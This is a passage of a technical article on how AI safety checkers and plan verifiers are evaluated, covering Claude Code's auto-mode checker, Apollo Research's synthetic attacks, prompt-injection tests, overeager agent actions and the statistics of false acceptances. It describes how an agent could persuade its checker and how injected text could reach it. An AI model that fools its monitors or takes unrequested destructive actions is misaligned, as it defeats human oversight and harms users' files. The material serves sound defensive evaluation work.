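Part of the difficulty is that the checker can't see who owns a job if that information appears only in a command's output. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and tool results from the checker's input, leaving the user's messages and the agent's commands. Otherwise the agent could persuade the checker to make a bad decision, or hostile instructions in a web page or file the agent had read could reach the checker.

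When Anthropic also showed the checker the agent's messages and the tool results, the checker performed worse on the overeager actions. Anthropic attributes this to the longer record being harder to read and exposing the checker to more of the agent's framing. Showing only the commands, without the user's messages, gave the fewest false acceptances, but the checker then blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons. It also describes adding the messages and the tool results together, so it isn't clear which made the checker perform worse.

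In another test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the checker, mainly by telling it whether a code repository is public, what state the project's files are in, and which kinds of data may go where. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Apollo had withheld some attacks, so Anthropic couldn't tune the checker to them. The new version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is good evidence that the checker catches more attacks, but Anthropic doesn't report what happened to false rejections, so some of the gain could come from rejecting more actions in general. Some could also come from other changes, though the extra facts were the main one. The attacks were harsher than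 normal use, and Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

The two results are compatible because the information comes from different places. The agent writes its own messages, and strangers may have written the files and web pages it reads. The facts about the surroundings come from the operator's settings or from Claude Code. For example, before running a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code looks up whether there are any and reports the result to the checker.

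How much information to give the checker is an open question. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists this among the problems in building such a checker, because too little information leaves out important details, while too much raises costs and can let hostile text reach it.

Missing facts cause false rejections too. By default, the checker trusts only the working folder and the repositories connected to it, so it may block a routine upload to the company's own storage. Repeated blocks for one destination usually mean the checker lacks context, according to Anthropic's guide. A company can provide that context by describing its trusted systems in ordinary sentences.

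Some facts are unavailable until a command runs. A "clean" command may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on the script it calls. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that first runs each command in a sandbox without network access. Caper gives the approving model a short report of what changed, then keeps or undoes the changes.

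They tested it on 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and command, but in one of them the tool that the command called also damaged a file. The table shows how one approving model did with different information:

| What the approving model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe tasks with a wrong block |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
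| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

More conversation reduced harm but increased wrong blocks. Predicting the effects prevented more harm but didn't make the model better at recognising safe tasks, while observing the effects improved both. Once the model had the observed effects, adding the conversation may have made it more lenient, since the number of tasks with harm rose from one to eight. The numbers are small, but the change is in the same direction as Anthropic's finding about the agent's messages.

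Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode on these tasks, and 62.7% of the dangerous ones ended in harm. Replacing its checker with Caper, with the same agent and approving model, lowered this to 6.9%. The approving model came from OpenAI, so the result is better evidence about judging commands by their text than about the checker Anthropic deploys. The researchers also designed the tasks so that the command's text wouldn't reveal the damage.

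### The checker and 1,053 people

Anthropic's August announcement compares the checker with the human approval it replaces. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

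Anthropic reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused only 6 that the checker allowed. The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both missed the same 110 commands, or 10.4%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 86.4% × 11.0%, or 9.5%, about 100 commands. The formula for shared errors gives an error correlation of only about 0.09.

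Even so, requiring approval from both the checker and the testers would have lowered the share of dangerous commands that got through only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker allowed. If their errors had been independent of the checker's, they would still have caught only about 16, because they missed 86% of dangerous commands overall.

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The checker's refusal rate stayed the same.

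It's unclear how far these results apply to people protecting their own work. The testers used an environment built for the study, so their mistakes had no consequences for them, and they didn't know the project as its owner would. The planted commands were also all clearly dangerous. Judging the overeager actions that the checker typically misses depends on knowing what the user meant, and users obviously know that better than the checker does. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

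Figures from real use agree with the study but are weaker evidence. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of manual-approval sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

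Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker uses hostile text to redirect an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without auto mode, so the checker had almost nothing to catch. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the blogger Willison (2026) accepted that the checker is better than constant requests for approval, but noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation.

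The tester study is a poor guide to how well people check plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they catch. But the difference suggests that people read plans more carefully than repeated permission requests.

Claude Code lets users divide the work this way. In plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, and it normally can't edit the project's files until the user approves the plan. The user can then switch to auto mode, in which the second model checks actions as the agent carries them out.

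For the server job, an employee would read the five steps once, and the checker would later receive the command to delete the originals. By default, the checker blocks actions that irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session, but a specific request from the user can override that rule. If the employee had specifically asked for the deletion, the checker would probably allow it. It would have received the earlier copy command, but not the output showing whether the copy worked.

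## How to measure a verifier's error rates

Anthropic could publish error rates for its action checker because it had collected actions for which it knew the correct verdicts. An operator who wants the same figures for a plan verifier needs a collection of plans with known correct verdicts. Published rates are no substitute, because a verifier's false-acceptance rate depends on which model's errors it is checking and on what its prompt contains.

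### Collecting plans and planting errors

The plans should come from the planner that the operator will use, working on real tasks with its usual tools. For the shared server, the office could log every plan the agent submits for a few weeks and draw a random sample. Each record needs a snapshot of the server and the documents from that day, since deleting a folder may be safe one day but break a legal hold the next. The office should also record whether each plan was a first draft or a resubmission, because bad plans make up a larger share of later drafts. It must set aside part of the sample while people adjust the verifier's prompt, or the final test will only show that the prompt works on the plans used to adjust it.

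A sample like this has enough good plans to measure false rejections, but few bad ones. If 2% of plans are bad, 1,000 plans contain about 20. Anthropic's test of real overeager actions had only 52 cases. The usual remedy is to plant errors in good plans. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) does this to test a judge of models' reasoning about software vulnerabilities, because no labelled collection of real reasoning errors existed.

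A planted error should be something the system would carry out, since ordinary software already catches errors such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) replaces one important value in an agent's tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London, another patient's identifier, or a date 180 days off. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, also ran each planted action on a copy of the database and kept only those the database accepted. Of their 200 planted errors in a simulated shop, half got a detail of a requested action wrong, 30% were actions nobody had asked for, and 20% affected a different customer's account.

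Each faulty sequence had a clean counterpart that differed only in the final action. Verifiers judged that action either alone or at the end of a longer sequence in which no step had run yet.

| Verifier | False acceptances, one action | False rejections, one action | False acceptances, eight actions | False rejections, eight actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.5% | 41.9% | 3.0% | 93.5% |
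| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.2% | 16.7% | 1.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5% | 9.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 3.2% | 0% | 100% |

Verifiers that read eight actions at once rejected almost everything, so without the clean twins, a tester would have concluded that they were nearly perfect. This is a problem for checking whole plans. The main cause seems to be missing information, because a verifier that reads eight steps in advance can't see the results that the later steps depend on. When Han and colleagues restored those results, Llama's catch rate exceeded its false-rejection rate by 49 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points before. The prompt may also have contributed, because it told verifiers not to treat a missing result as an error, but also to require that every important identifier come from a result they could see.

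The clean twins were the benchmark's reference solutions. A deployed verifier checks plans that the planner wrote, so an operator should measure false rejections on the planner's good plans.

### Whether planted errors are easier to catch

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to notice planted mistakes in multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku. The planted mistakes were designed to imitate natural ones. In multiplication, at least 95% of the natural errors they examined also appeared, digit for digit, among 10,000 planted samples. The models still recognised natural errors far less often than planted ones. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted errors but 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3's rate fell from 83% to 20%. The smallest drop was from 100% to 78%.

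This is an extreme case because the models had trained on the planted errors. The natural errors also came from a version of the same model, so part of the drop probably comes from models' tendency to miss their own mistakes, described earlier. A verifier that hasn't trained on planted errors should show a smaller gap. But the Medicaid study also found a gap, with models missing far more hazards in real patients' messages than in scripted cases.

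One reason may be that invented errors are tidier than real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), about two-thirds of the model-written faulty programs had a single mistake in a condition or a boundary, while 28% of real students' programs had logical errors that fitted none of the study's named categories. Yet human raters mistook 84% of the model-written programs for students' work and found them more plausible than the real ones.

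That result weakens the case for two sets of planted errors made for teams of AI agents. In *CORRECT* (2025), people labelled 47.1% of the planted failures as genuine and recognised only 42.3% of the genuine ones. *Aegis* (2025) compares numerical representations of planted and real failures and finds that they overlap heavily. Both comparisons show that the planted failures look real, but a verifier might still catch them more often than real ones.

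An operator should therefore report results for planted and natural errors separately, and give more weight to the natural errors even when there are few. Planted errors should also occur in roughly the same proportions as the planner's natural errors, because a check can miss some types more often than others. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) tests its checks on real errors that models made when turning problems into mathematical form. One check missed 5% of the errors in variables, 21% of those in constraints and 28% of those in parameters. A test set of mostly variable errors would make that check look far better than it is.

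### Deciding which plans were bad

Every plan in the test needs a ground-truth label. A sound verifier can supply it if someone has written an accurate formal description of the task. Otherwise, the tester can run the plan on a copy of the server and compare the files before and after. The comparison will show that the plan deleted an original with no backup, but not that the file was under legal hold. People who know the rules have to supply the label in cases like that.

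The experts should work independently and without seeing the verifier's verdict, which could sway them. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) checked for a similar influence when they asked two models to predict how a German lymphoma guideline would change in its next edition. Two specialists who knew which model had written each prediction scored the models at 40% and 36.7%. A third clinician, who didn't know, scored them at 38.3% and 35%, so knowing the model seems to have made little difference.

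Experts will disagree about some plans, and a report should state how often. The error rates are also worth calculating twice, once on all plans and once on only those where the experts were unanimous. If the experts split on 10% of plans, a measured error rate of 3% may depend as much on which experts were chosen as on the verifier.

If a model supplies the labels and shares the verifier's errors, it will mark false acceptances as correct. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation systems either treat a judge's output as the truth or apply rough corrections. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), people scored only 15 of the 54 code samples used as ground truth, and a model calibrated against those people labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges this as a weakness, since agreement with such labels is partly agreement between models.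 A panel of models has the same problem. Kohli's nine models had 2.2 effective votes, compared with 5.8 for the human annotators.

### Misses hide among the accepted plans

Reviewing only the plans that a verifier rejects can't reveal false acceptances, though it saves a lot of work. Another experiment in the oncology study used this design. Gemini 2.5 Pro read 28 cancer guidelines that medical societies had updated in 2025, and listed suspected errors. OpenAI's o4-mini-high then checked and filtered the list, and two people verified the flags.

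The models found a median of 16.5 language and formatting errors per guideline, and some substantive errors. One was a mistake in the Sokal score formula that could class a high-risk leukaemia patient as low-risk. Running the models cost less than 50 cents per guideline, and checking the errors they flagged took 10 to 15 minutes.

The guidelines contained errors that human review had missed, and two models could find some of them cheaply. Researchers can use this design to calculate what share of the flags were correct, but not how many errors remain, because 16 correct flags per guideline could be nearly all of the errors or a tenth of them. Knauer and colleagues acknowledge that the miss rate is unknown, since nobody reread the guidelines in full. The design also doesn't separate the two models' contributions. Someone would have to check the flags the second model removed to learn whether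 any were genuine errors.

In the first section's example, the verifier rejects 670 of the careful planner's 10,000 plans. A person who reviews only those 670 will find 180 bad plans and 490 good ones, but will not see the other 20 bad plans, which are among the 9,330 that the verifier accepted.

The remedy is to label a random sample of accepted plans too. If the office checks 1,000 of them and finds two bad ones, it can estimate that all 9,330 accepted plans contain about 19 bad ones. The false-acceptance rate is then 19 / (180 + 19), or a little over 9%. But this estimate rests on only two cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 3% to 27%. The office could get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by sampling risky plans more heavily, such as those that delete files, as long as it knows each plan's chance of selection and weights the results to match.

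### How many plans are enough

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent cases, a common choice is the Wilson interval, where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

interval = (*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Anthropic's 17% miss rate on 52 overeager actions corresponds to 9 misses. The formula gives an interval of roughly 9% to 30%, so the checker could be stopping anywhere from 70% to 91% of such actions. Claude Opus 4.8's low false-rejection rate in the test of single actions is no more certain. The retail percentages suggest about 31 clean twins, and one rejection among 31 gives an interval of about 1% to 16%.

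A test with no misses doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true false-acceptance rate is *a*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* bad plans is (1 − *a*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *a*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *a* ≈ 3/*n*

If a verifier catches all 30 bad plans in a test, we can conclude only that its miss rate is probably below 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 bad plans with no misses, about 475 with one miss, or about 630 with two. If 2% of a planner's plans are bad, collecting 300 bad plans that the planner produced itself means labelling about 15,000 plans, so almost everyone relies partly on planted errors.

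These formulas assume that the cases are independent. Three hundred versions of one plan for clearing a disk don't count as 300 independent cases, because a verifier that misses the problem in one version is likely to miss it in the others.

### Letting a model do some of the labelling

Few offices can have experts label thousands of plans, so a model may have to grade most of them. The share it marks as good will usually be too high or too low, depending on the true share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It will mark 60% of answers as right when 50% are, and 84% when 90% are. Its figure is correct only when the true share is 75%.

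Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978. The grader accepts good items at a rate of 1 − *r* and bad ones at a rate of *a*, so the share it marks as good is a mixture of the two. Solving for the true share gives:

true share of good items = (share marked good − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *r*)

In the first example, that is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 50%, the correct figure. The operator has to estimate *a* and *r* from a calibration set that both experts and the grader have labelled, and the result is only as precise as those estimates. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers in the calibration set, the interval around the 50% estimate runs from about 41% to 59%, even if the grader marks millions of further answers. To narrow it, Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten right and ten wrong answers, then using the grader's errors on them to decide how to divide the remaining labels between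 the two kinds.

The same formula can estimate the share of plans that are unsafe, which the first section left open, from how often a verifier rejects plans. This estimate is very uncertain when unsafe actions are rare, as in OpenAI's illustrative snapshot. The reviewer denied 7 of 720 actions, or 0.97%, and its measured false-rejection rate was 0.9%, so false rejections alone could explain the denials. The corrected estimate is that 0.08% of the actions were unsafe, but with so few denials, anything from zero to about 1.2% is plausible.

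A grader model's errors also make it hard to show that few plans are bad. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes how to adjust the pass mark for these errors. Suppose you want to show that under 1% of accepted plans are bad, using a grader that flags 90% of bad plans and 5% of good ones. If exactly 1% were bad, the grader would flag 5.85% of plans, so the pass mark is 5.85%. If none were bad, it would still flag 5%. Telling 5% from 5.85% takes thousands of plans. If the grader actually flags 6% of good plans, the test is useless, because it would flag more than 5.85% even if every plan were good.

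The denominator, 1 − *a* − *r*, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies every error in the estimates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that *J* can change with the model being graded. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3.

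Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the uncorrected grades put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. A different correction method, with separate calibration data for each model, correctly ranked Gemma ahead, although most of those estimates overstated its lead. Lee and colleagues argue that calibration can carry over to new data, but they assume in their proof that the grader's error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler's results contradict that assumption, as does the earlier finding that verifiers miss more of the errors made by stronger models. An operator who changes planners should collect new calibration labels.

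Fiedler also recommends stating whether a figure is raw or corrected, where the calibration labels came from and how many there were, and which sources of randomness the confidence interval covers. The report should include both of the grader's error rates and *J*, and its claims should be weaker when *J* is low.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many expert labels a model grader can save. They considered methods that estimate the grader's bias on a small set with expert labels and subtract it from the grader's results on a large set. What such a method gains depends on the correlation ρ between the grader's marks and the true ones:

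expert labels needed with the grader / labels needed without it ≥ 1 − ρ²

If the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the grader can at most halve the number of expert labels needed, however many items it marks.

Suppose a verifier's verdicts are correct 95% of the time, and a grader approves 93% of the correct verdicts and catches 60% of the wrong ones. The grader then agrees with the experts on 91% of plans, mainly because most of the verdicts are correct. But the squared correlation between its judgments and the experts' (ρ²) is only 0.15, so an office that needed 400 expert labels without the grader would still need about 340 with it.

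In experiments on general-knowledge questions and chatbot replies, using a model as the grader could save less than half of the labels at best, except when leading models graded a much weaker one. The same limit applies to cheap human labellers who are no more accurate than the model they grade. It doesn't apply when grading is much easier than the original task. For example, a grader that can check which files survived on a copy of the server has a far easier job than the verifier that read the plan in advance, so it could save many more labels.

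### A consistency test that needs no labels

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without expert labels. The tester writes a claim and its opposite, so that exactly one is true, and asks two models about each claim separately. For the server plan, the claims could be "every file on the deletion list is in the backup" and "at least one file on the deletion list is missing from the backup". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If the planner and the verifier each accept both claims, they have made the same mistake, and the tester can detect it without knowing whether the backup is complete.

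Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. The test counts these six, so the rate of shared errors is at least 6%. In the other four, both models reject the true claim. Their answers are consistent and look the same as agreement on the truth, so no consistency test can detect these errors. The unlabelled answers can't provide a useful upper limit either, because the only certain one is the rate at which both models accept the same claim.

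In the models' raw answers, the test caught 71% to 98% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. Much of that was due to the bias toward yes mentioned earlier, and correcting for it lowered the range to 30% to 78%. A model that has learned to answer opposites consistently will rarely contradict itself, so a low count of contradictions is a poor measure of how often it is wrong.

The test also depends on each pair containing statements that cannot both be true. "The backup disk is connected" and "the backup disk is full" can both be true, so two models that accept both may be right. If a model writes the pairs, a person should check a sample of them.

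### Repeat runs, rewording and undecided verdicts

A single run can misrepresent a verifier whose verdicts vary. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a judge compared pairs of items repeatedly, and for 43% of the pairs it preferred a given item between 20% and 80% of the time. Running a plan verifier five times on each plan shows how much its verdicts vary. If it accepts a bad plan in two of the five runs, that plan counts as 0.4 of a miss.

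Running a verifier five times on each of 52 plans gives 260 results, but they are evidence about only 52 plans. The tester can account for this with the bootstrap, as Kohli did. The tester draws a new set of plans at random from the originals, allowing repeats and keeping all the runs for each plan together, then recalculates the error rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated rates gives a 95% confidence interval.

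Repeat runs can't reveal a mistake that the verifier makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that such errors were often specific to one model, so a second model may expose some of them. Rewording the plan or the policy, or reordering steps that don't depend on each other, may expose others. Kohli repeated the panel experiment with three versions of the prompt and two settings for randomness, and the number of effective votes hardly changed.

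Some verdicts will be neither "accept" nor "reject", because the model asks for more information, runs out of time or returns something unreadable. When these are rare, it hardly matters how the tester counts them. Kohli's judges gave 28 unreadable answers, fewer than one in a thousand, and the study replaced them with random ones. In the plan-checking study by Ramani and colleagues, undecided cases were common enough to change the results. The paper leaves them out but warns that other choices would give different scores, and its figures are detailed enough to calculate how different:

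| Treatment of undecided plans | GPT-5, false acceptances | GPT-5, false rejections | GPT-4o, false acceptances | GPT-4o, false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.7% | 6.7% | 40% | 54% |
| Counted as rejected | 0.7% | 12.6% | 27% | 71% |
| Counted as accepted | 8.2% | 6.2% | 59% | 34% |

These rates are for the method that translates each plan into a formal model. The correct row is the one that matches what the system does in practice. If undecided plans go to a person, the operator should report the undecided share separately for good and bad plans, because those shares determine how much work that person will have.

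### Separating retrieval misses from misjudgements

A verifier that searches a document store can accept a bad plan because the search missed the relevant rule or because the model misapplied a rule it had. A single overall error rate doesn't distinguish between these failures, which need different fixes.

The oncology study tested parts of a similar job separately. When o4-mini-high was given a trial's name and had to look up its details, it was right 99.2% of the time. When it had to find the trials itself and write a guideline update, only 16 of the 26 statistical results it quoted were correct, with 11 of 13 right in the first half of the draft and 5 of 13 in the second. The sample is small and the task was writing rather than checking, but looking up individual trials is unlikely to have been the weak step.

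To do the same for a plan verifier, an expert first marks the passage that each bad plan violates. The tester then runs the verifier normally and records whether the search returned that passage. Finally, the tester runs it again with the correct passage supplied by hand. With 200 bad plans, the results might be:

| | Search found the rule | Search missed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans | 160 | 40 |
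| Accepted in the normal run | 12 | 18 |
| Still accepted with the rule supplied | 12 | 3 |

The verifier normally accepts 30 of 200 flawed plans, a false-acceptance rate of 15%. When given the relevant rule, it rejects 15 of those 30, so those 15 errors were retrieval misses and the other 15 were misjudgements. A perfect search would therefore halve the rate to 7.5%. Any further improvement would have to come from a better model, a clearer policy or more time to reason.

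The verifier also rejected 22 bad plans even though the search had missed the relevant rule. The tester should read its reasons, because a rejection for an unrelated fault will disappear when the planner fixes that fault and resubmits.

A third run can add the relevant facts, such as the current list of folders on legal hold. If the verifier accepts a bad plan when it has only the rule but rejects it when it also has the list, the remedy is to give the verifier access to the list. The tester needs to do the same runs on the good plans, because an outdated or irrelevant passage can cause a false rejection, and the tester can detect this only by replacing the passage with the right one.

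## Deciding whether a measured verifier is good enough to rely on

Once the office knows its verifier's error rates, it has to decide which plans may run on the verifier's approval alone. That depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Missing one bad plan in ten may be tolerable when the plans sort files into folders, but not when they delete the only copy of a file.

### Four options compared

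If the verifier accepted 10 of the 100 bad plans in its test, its measured false-acceptance rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval extends up to 17.4%. The office should base its decision on the higher figure, because overestimating the rate means doing some unnecessary reviews, while underestimating it means losing files.

Suppose also that 2% of the planner's plans are bad and that the verifier rejects 5% of the good ones. Each wrong rejection costs $20 in staff time. A person can read a plan for $5 and misses 5% of the bad ones. The verifier costs so little to run that the office can ignore it. The expected loss is then:

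expected loss = (bad plans that run × harm of each) + (good plans rejected × $20) + (plans a person reads × $5)

The office can run every plan unchecked, rely on the verifier alone, have a person also read the riskier plans that the verifier accepts, or have a person read every accepted plan. In this example, the riskier plans are those that delete or overwrite something, and they make up 20% of the good plans and 80% of the bad ones. The table gives the expected loss per 1,000 plans for different amounts of harm per bad plan.

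| Option | Bad plans that run | $40 harm | $200 harm | $2,000 harm | $50,000 harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 20 | **$800** | $4,000 | $40,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Verifier alone | 3.5 | $1,100 | **$1,700** | $7,900 | $175,000 |
| Verifier, and a person reads risky plans | 0.84 | $2,000 | $2,100 | **$3,600** | $43,700 |
| Verifier, and a person reads every accepted plan | 0.17 | $5,700 | $5,700 | $6,000 | **$14,400** |

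A misfiled folder might cost $40, and the permanent loss of records that the company needs in court might cost $50,000. Each option is cheapest at one of these four levels of harm. The upper confidence limit matters most near the levels where the cheapest option changes. At the measured rate of 10%, full review is cheapest only when a bad plan does more than about $9,800 of harm, but at the upper limit of 17.4%, that threshold falls to about $5,600.

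A 5% error rate for the person may be optimistic, given that testers in Anthropic's study approved 86% of the dangerous commands. People may also miss the same bad plans as the verifier. If they missed half of the bad plans it accepted, the expected loss under full review at $50,000 of harm would be about $92,700 instead of $14,400.

For some jobs, none of the four options is acceptable. If a bad plan caused $10 million of harm, even full review would leave an expected loss of about $1,700 per plan, and few plans to tidy a server are worth that much. In that case, the office should not give the job to the agent.

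An unreliable check can also be worth running. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, illustrate this with a 2023 experiment by Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, in which GPT-4 judged 100 block-stacking plans. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones. Using it would therefore take 100 checks and lose one valid plan to prevent seven invalid plans from running, which is well worth it if invalid plans do much damage. But 41% of the accepted plans would still be invalid, compared with 45% of all plans before the check.

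### Letting the verifier decide only when it is confident

In the third option, what a plan does determines whether a person reads it. The office could instead use the verifier's confidence, letting the verifier decide when its confidence is above a threshold and having a person decide the rest.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, work out the best rule when the verifier gives each item a probability *w* of being good and a person's verdict is always right. In terms of the office's costs, accepting a plan has an expected cost of (1 − *w*) × harm, rejecting it costs *w* × $20, and asking a person costs $5. The office should choose whichever is cheapest. It should therefore reject a plan when *w* is below 25%, and accept it only when:

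*w* > 1 − (cost of a review / harm)

That threshold is 97.5% for $200 of harm, 99.75% for $2,000 and 99.99% for $50,000.

The rule works only if the verifier is calibrated, meaning that 97.5% of the plans it scores at 97.5% are good. Kiyani and colleagues point out that calibration alone is not enough. A verifier that scored every plan from this planner at 98% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling good plans from bad ones.

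Models tend to be overconfident, so the office can't rely on their confidence scores alone. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets the confidence threshold using cases that people have already labelled. Its AI judges chose the better of two summaries or chatbot replies. To measure a judge's confidence, the researchers prompted it up to five times, each time with different examples of human choices, and averaged its probabilities.

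They then start with a strict threshold, such as 0.999, count how often the judge's verdicts above it disagree with the human majority, and use that count to calculate an upper confidence limit for the true rate of disagreement. They lower the threshold step by step and keep the last one before the limit exceeds the rate they will tolerate. For example, one disagreement in 50 verdicts is a measured rate of 2%, but the 90% upper limit is 7.6%. That threshold would pass if the tolerated rate were 10% and fail if it were 5%.

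If the target is 85% agreement, the guarantee is that for at least 90% of possible calibration samples, the judge will agree with the human majority on at least 85% of the new cases it decides. Jung and colleagues tested this on chatbot replies, with 1,000 random splits of the data and 500 calibration cases in each.

| How they set the threshold | Cases decided | Splits that met the 85% target |
|---|---|---|
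| GPT-4's confidence at face value | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4's measured disagreement rate | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Upper confidence limit, with cheaper models judging first | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Relying on the measured rate is risky, since it missed the target in almost half of the splits in the second row. In the third row, GPT-4 was given only the cases on which two cheaper models were unsure, and it made 17.5% of the decisions. People also agreed less with each other on the undecided cases.

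A plan verifier needs a different version of this procedure, because the guarantee covers overall agreement, which can be high even for a verifier that accepts every plan. The office should therefore apply the procedure only to accepted plans, so that it controls the residual risk. Showing with 90% confidence that this risk is below 1% requires 230 accepted plans above the threshold, all of them good.

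KnowNo, a method for robots, applies a similar idea to the planner's own choices. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when it can see a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model writes several possible next steps as multiple-choice options, with "an option not listed here" as the last, and then gives each option a probability.

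The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. The researchers label about 400 scenarios and record the probability that the model gave the correct option in each. For a target of 85%, they rank these probabilities from highest to lowest and use the 341st as the threshold. In practice they set it slightly lower, so that the guarantee holds for 99% of calibration sets. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If only one remains, the robot acts on it; otherwise it asks a person to choose.

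The set then contains the correct option in at least 85% of new scenarios, and the robot succeeds at least that often. This assumes that the person answers correctly, the model has an accurate description of the room, and the robot can carry out the step it chooses. For jobs with several steps, Ren and colleagues treat the whole sequence as one case and score it by its least confident step.

This guarantee still holds with a weak model, but the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen task with an 85% target, the robot needed help in 67% of trials with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5. In a sorting task with a 75% target, the robot's plans succeeded 76% of the time, up from 41% without help, but the robot asked at least one question in 92% of trials.

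The guarantee is also an average over all scenarios, so a robot could meet an 85% target and still choose the metal bowl every time if such cases were rare enough. An office that calibrates on all its plans has the same problem with the few that touch legal records, so it should calibrate those separately.

### When new plans differ from the calibration plans

Both methods assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. A new planner breaks this assumption because its errors may be harder to spot than the old planner's. If the office set its threshold using the old planner's errors, the guarantee does not apply to the new planner's errors.

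Jung and colleagues tested their method on chatbots that were absent from the calibration data. It still met its target in more than 90% of splits, although at the 85% level it decided 55.4% of cases instead of 63.2%. But they had divided the chatbots at random, so the new ones were no stronger on average than the old, whereas an office that upgrades its planner usually gets a stronger model.

Kiyani and colleagues propose an algorithm that avoids the assumption by adjusting its thresholds as it runs. A person checks every case in the uncertain middle range and a small random share of the rest. When the person finds a bad case, the acceptance threshold rises if the verifier would have accepted it and falls slightly if not. Random checks are rare, so each one moves the threshold further. Over a long run, the false-acceptance rate stays close to the chosen limit even if the planner changes.

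*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends this to several verifiers, each with its own thresholds. The system learns which verifier to consult, because one that suits easy cases may be overconfident on hard ones. On mathematics, logic and factual questions, it was more accurate and cheaper than the single-verifier method.

These algorithms adjust the threshold only after detecting errors, so some bad plans will run before the threshold is right for a new planner. That may be acceptable when the office can restore the files, but not when the first mistake is permanent.

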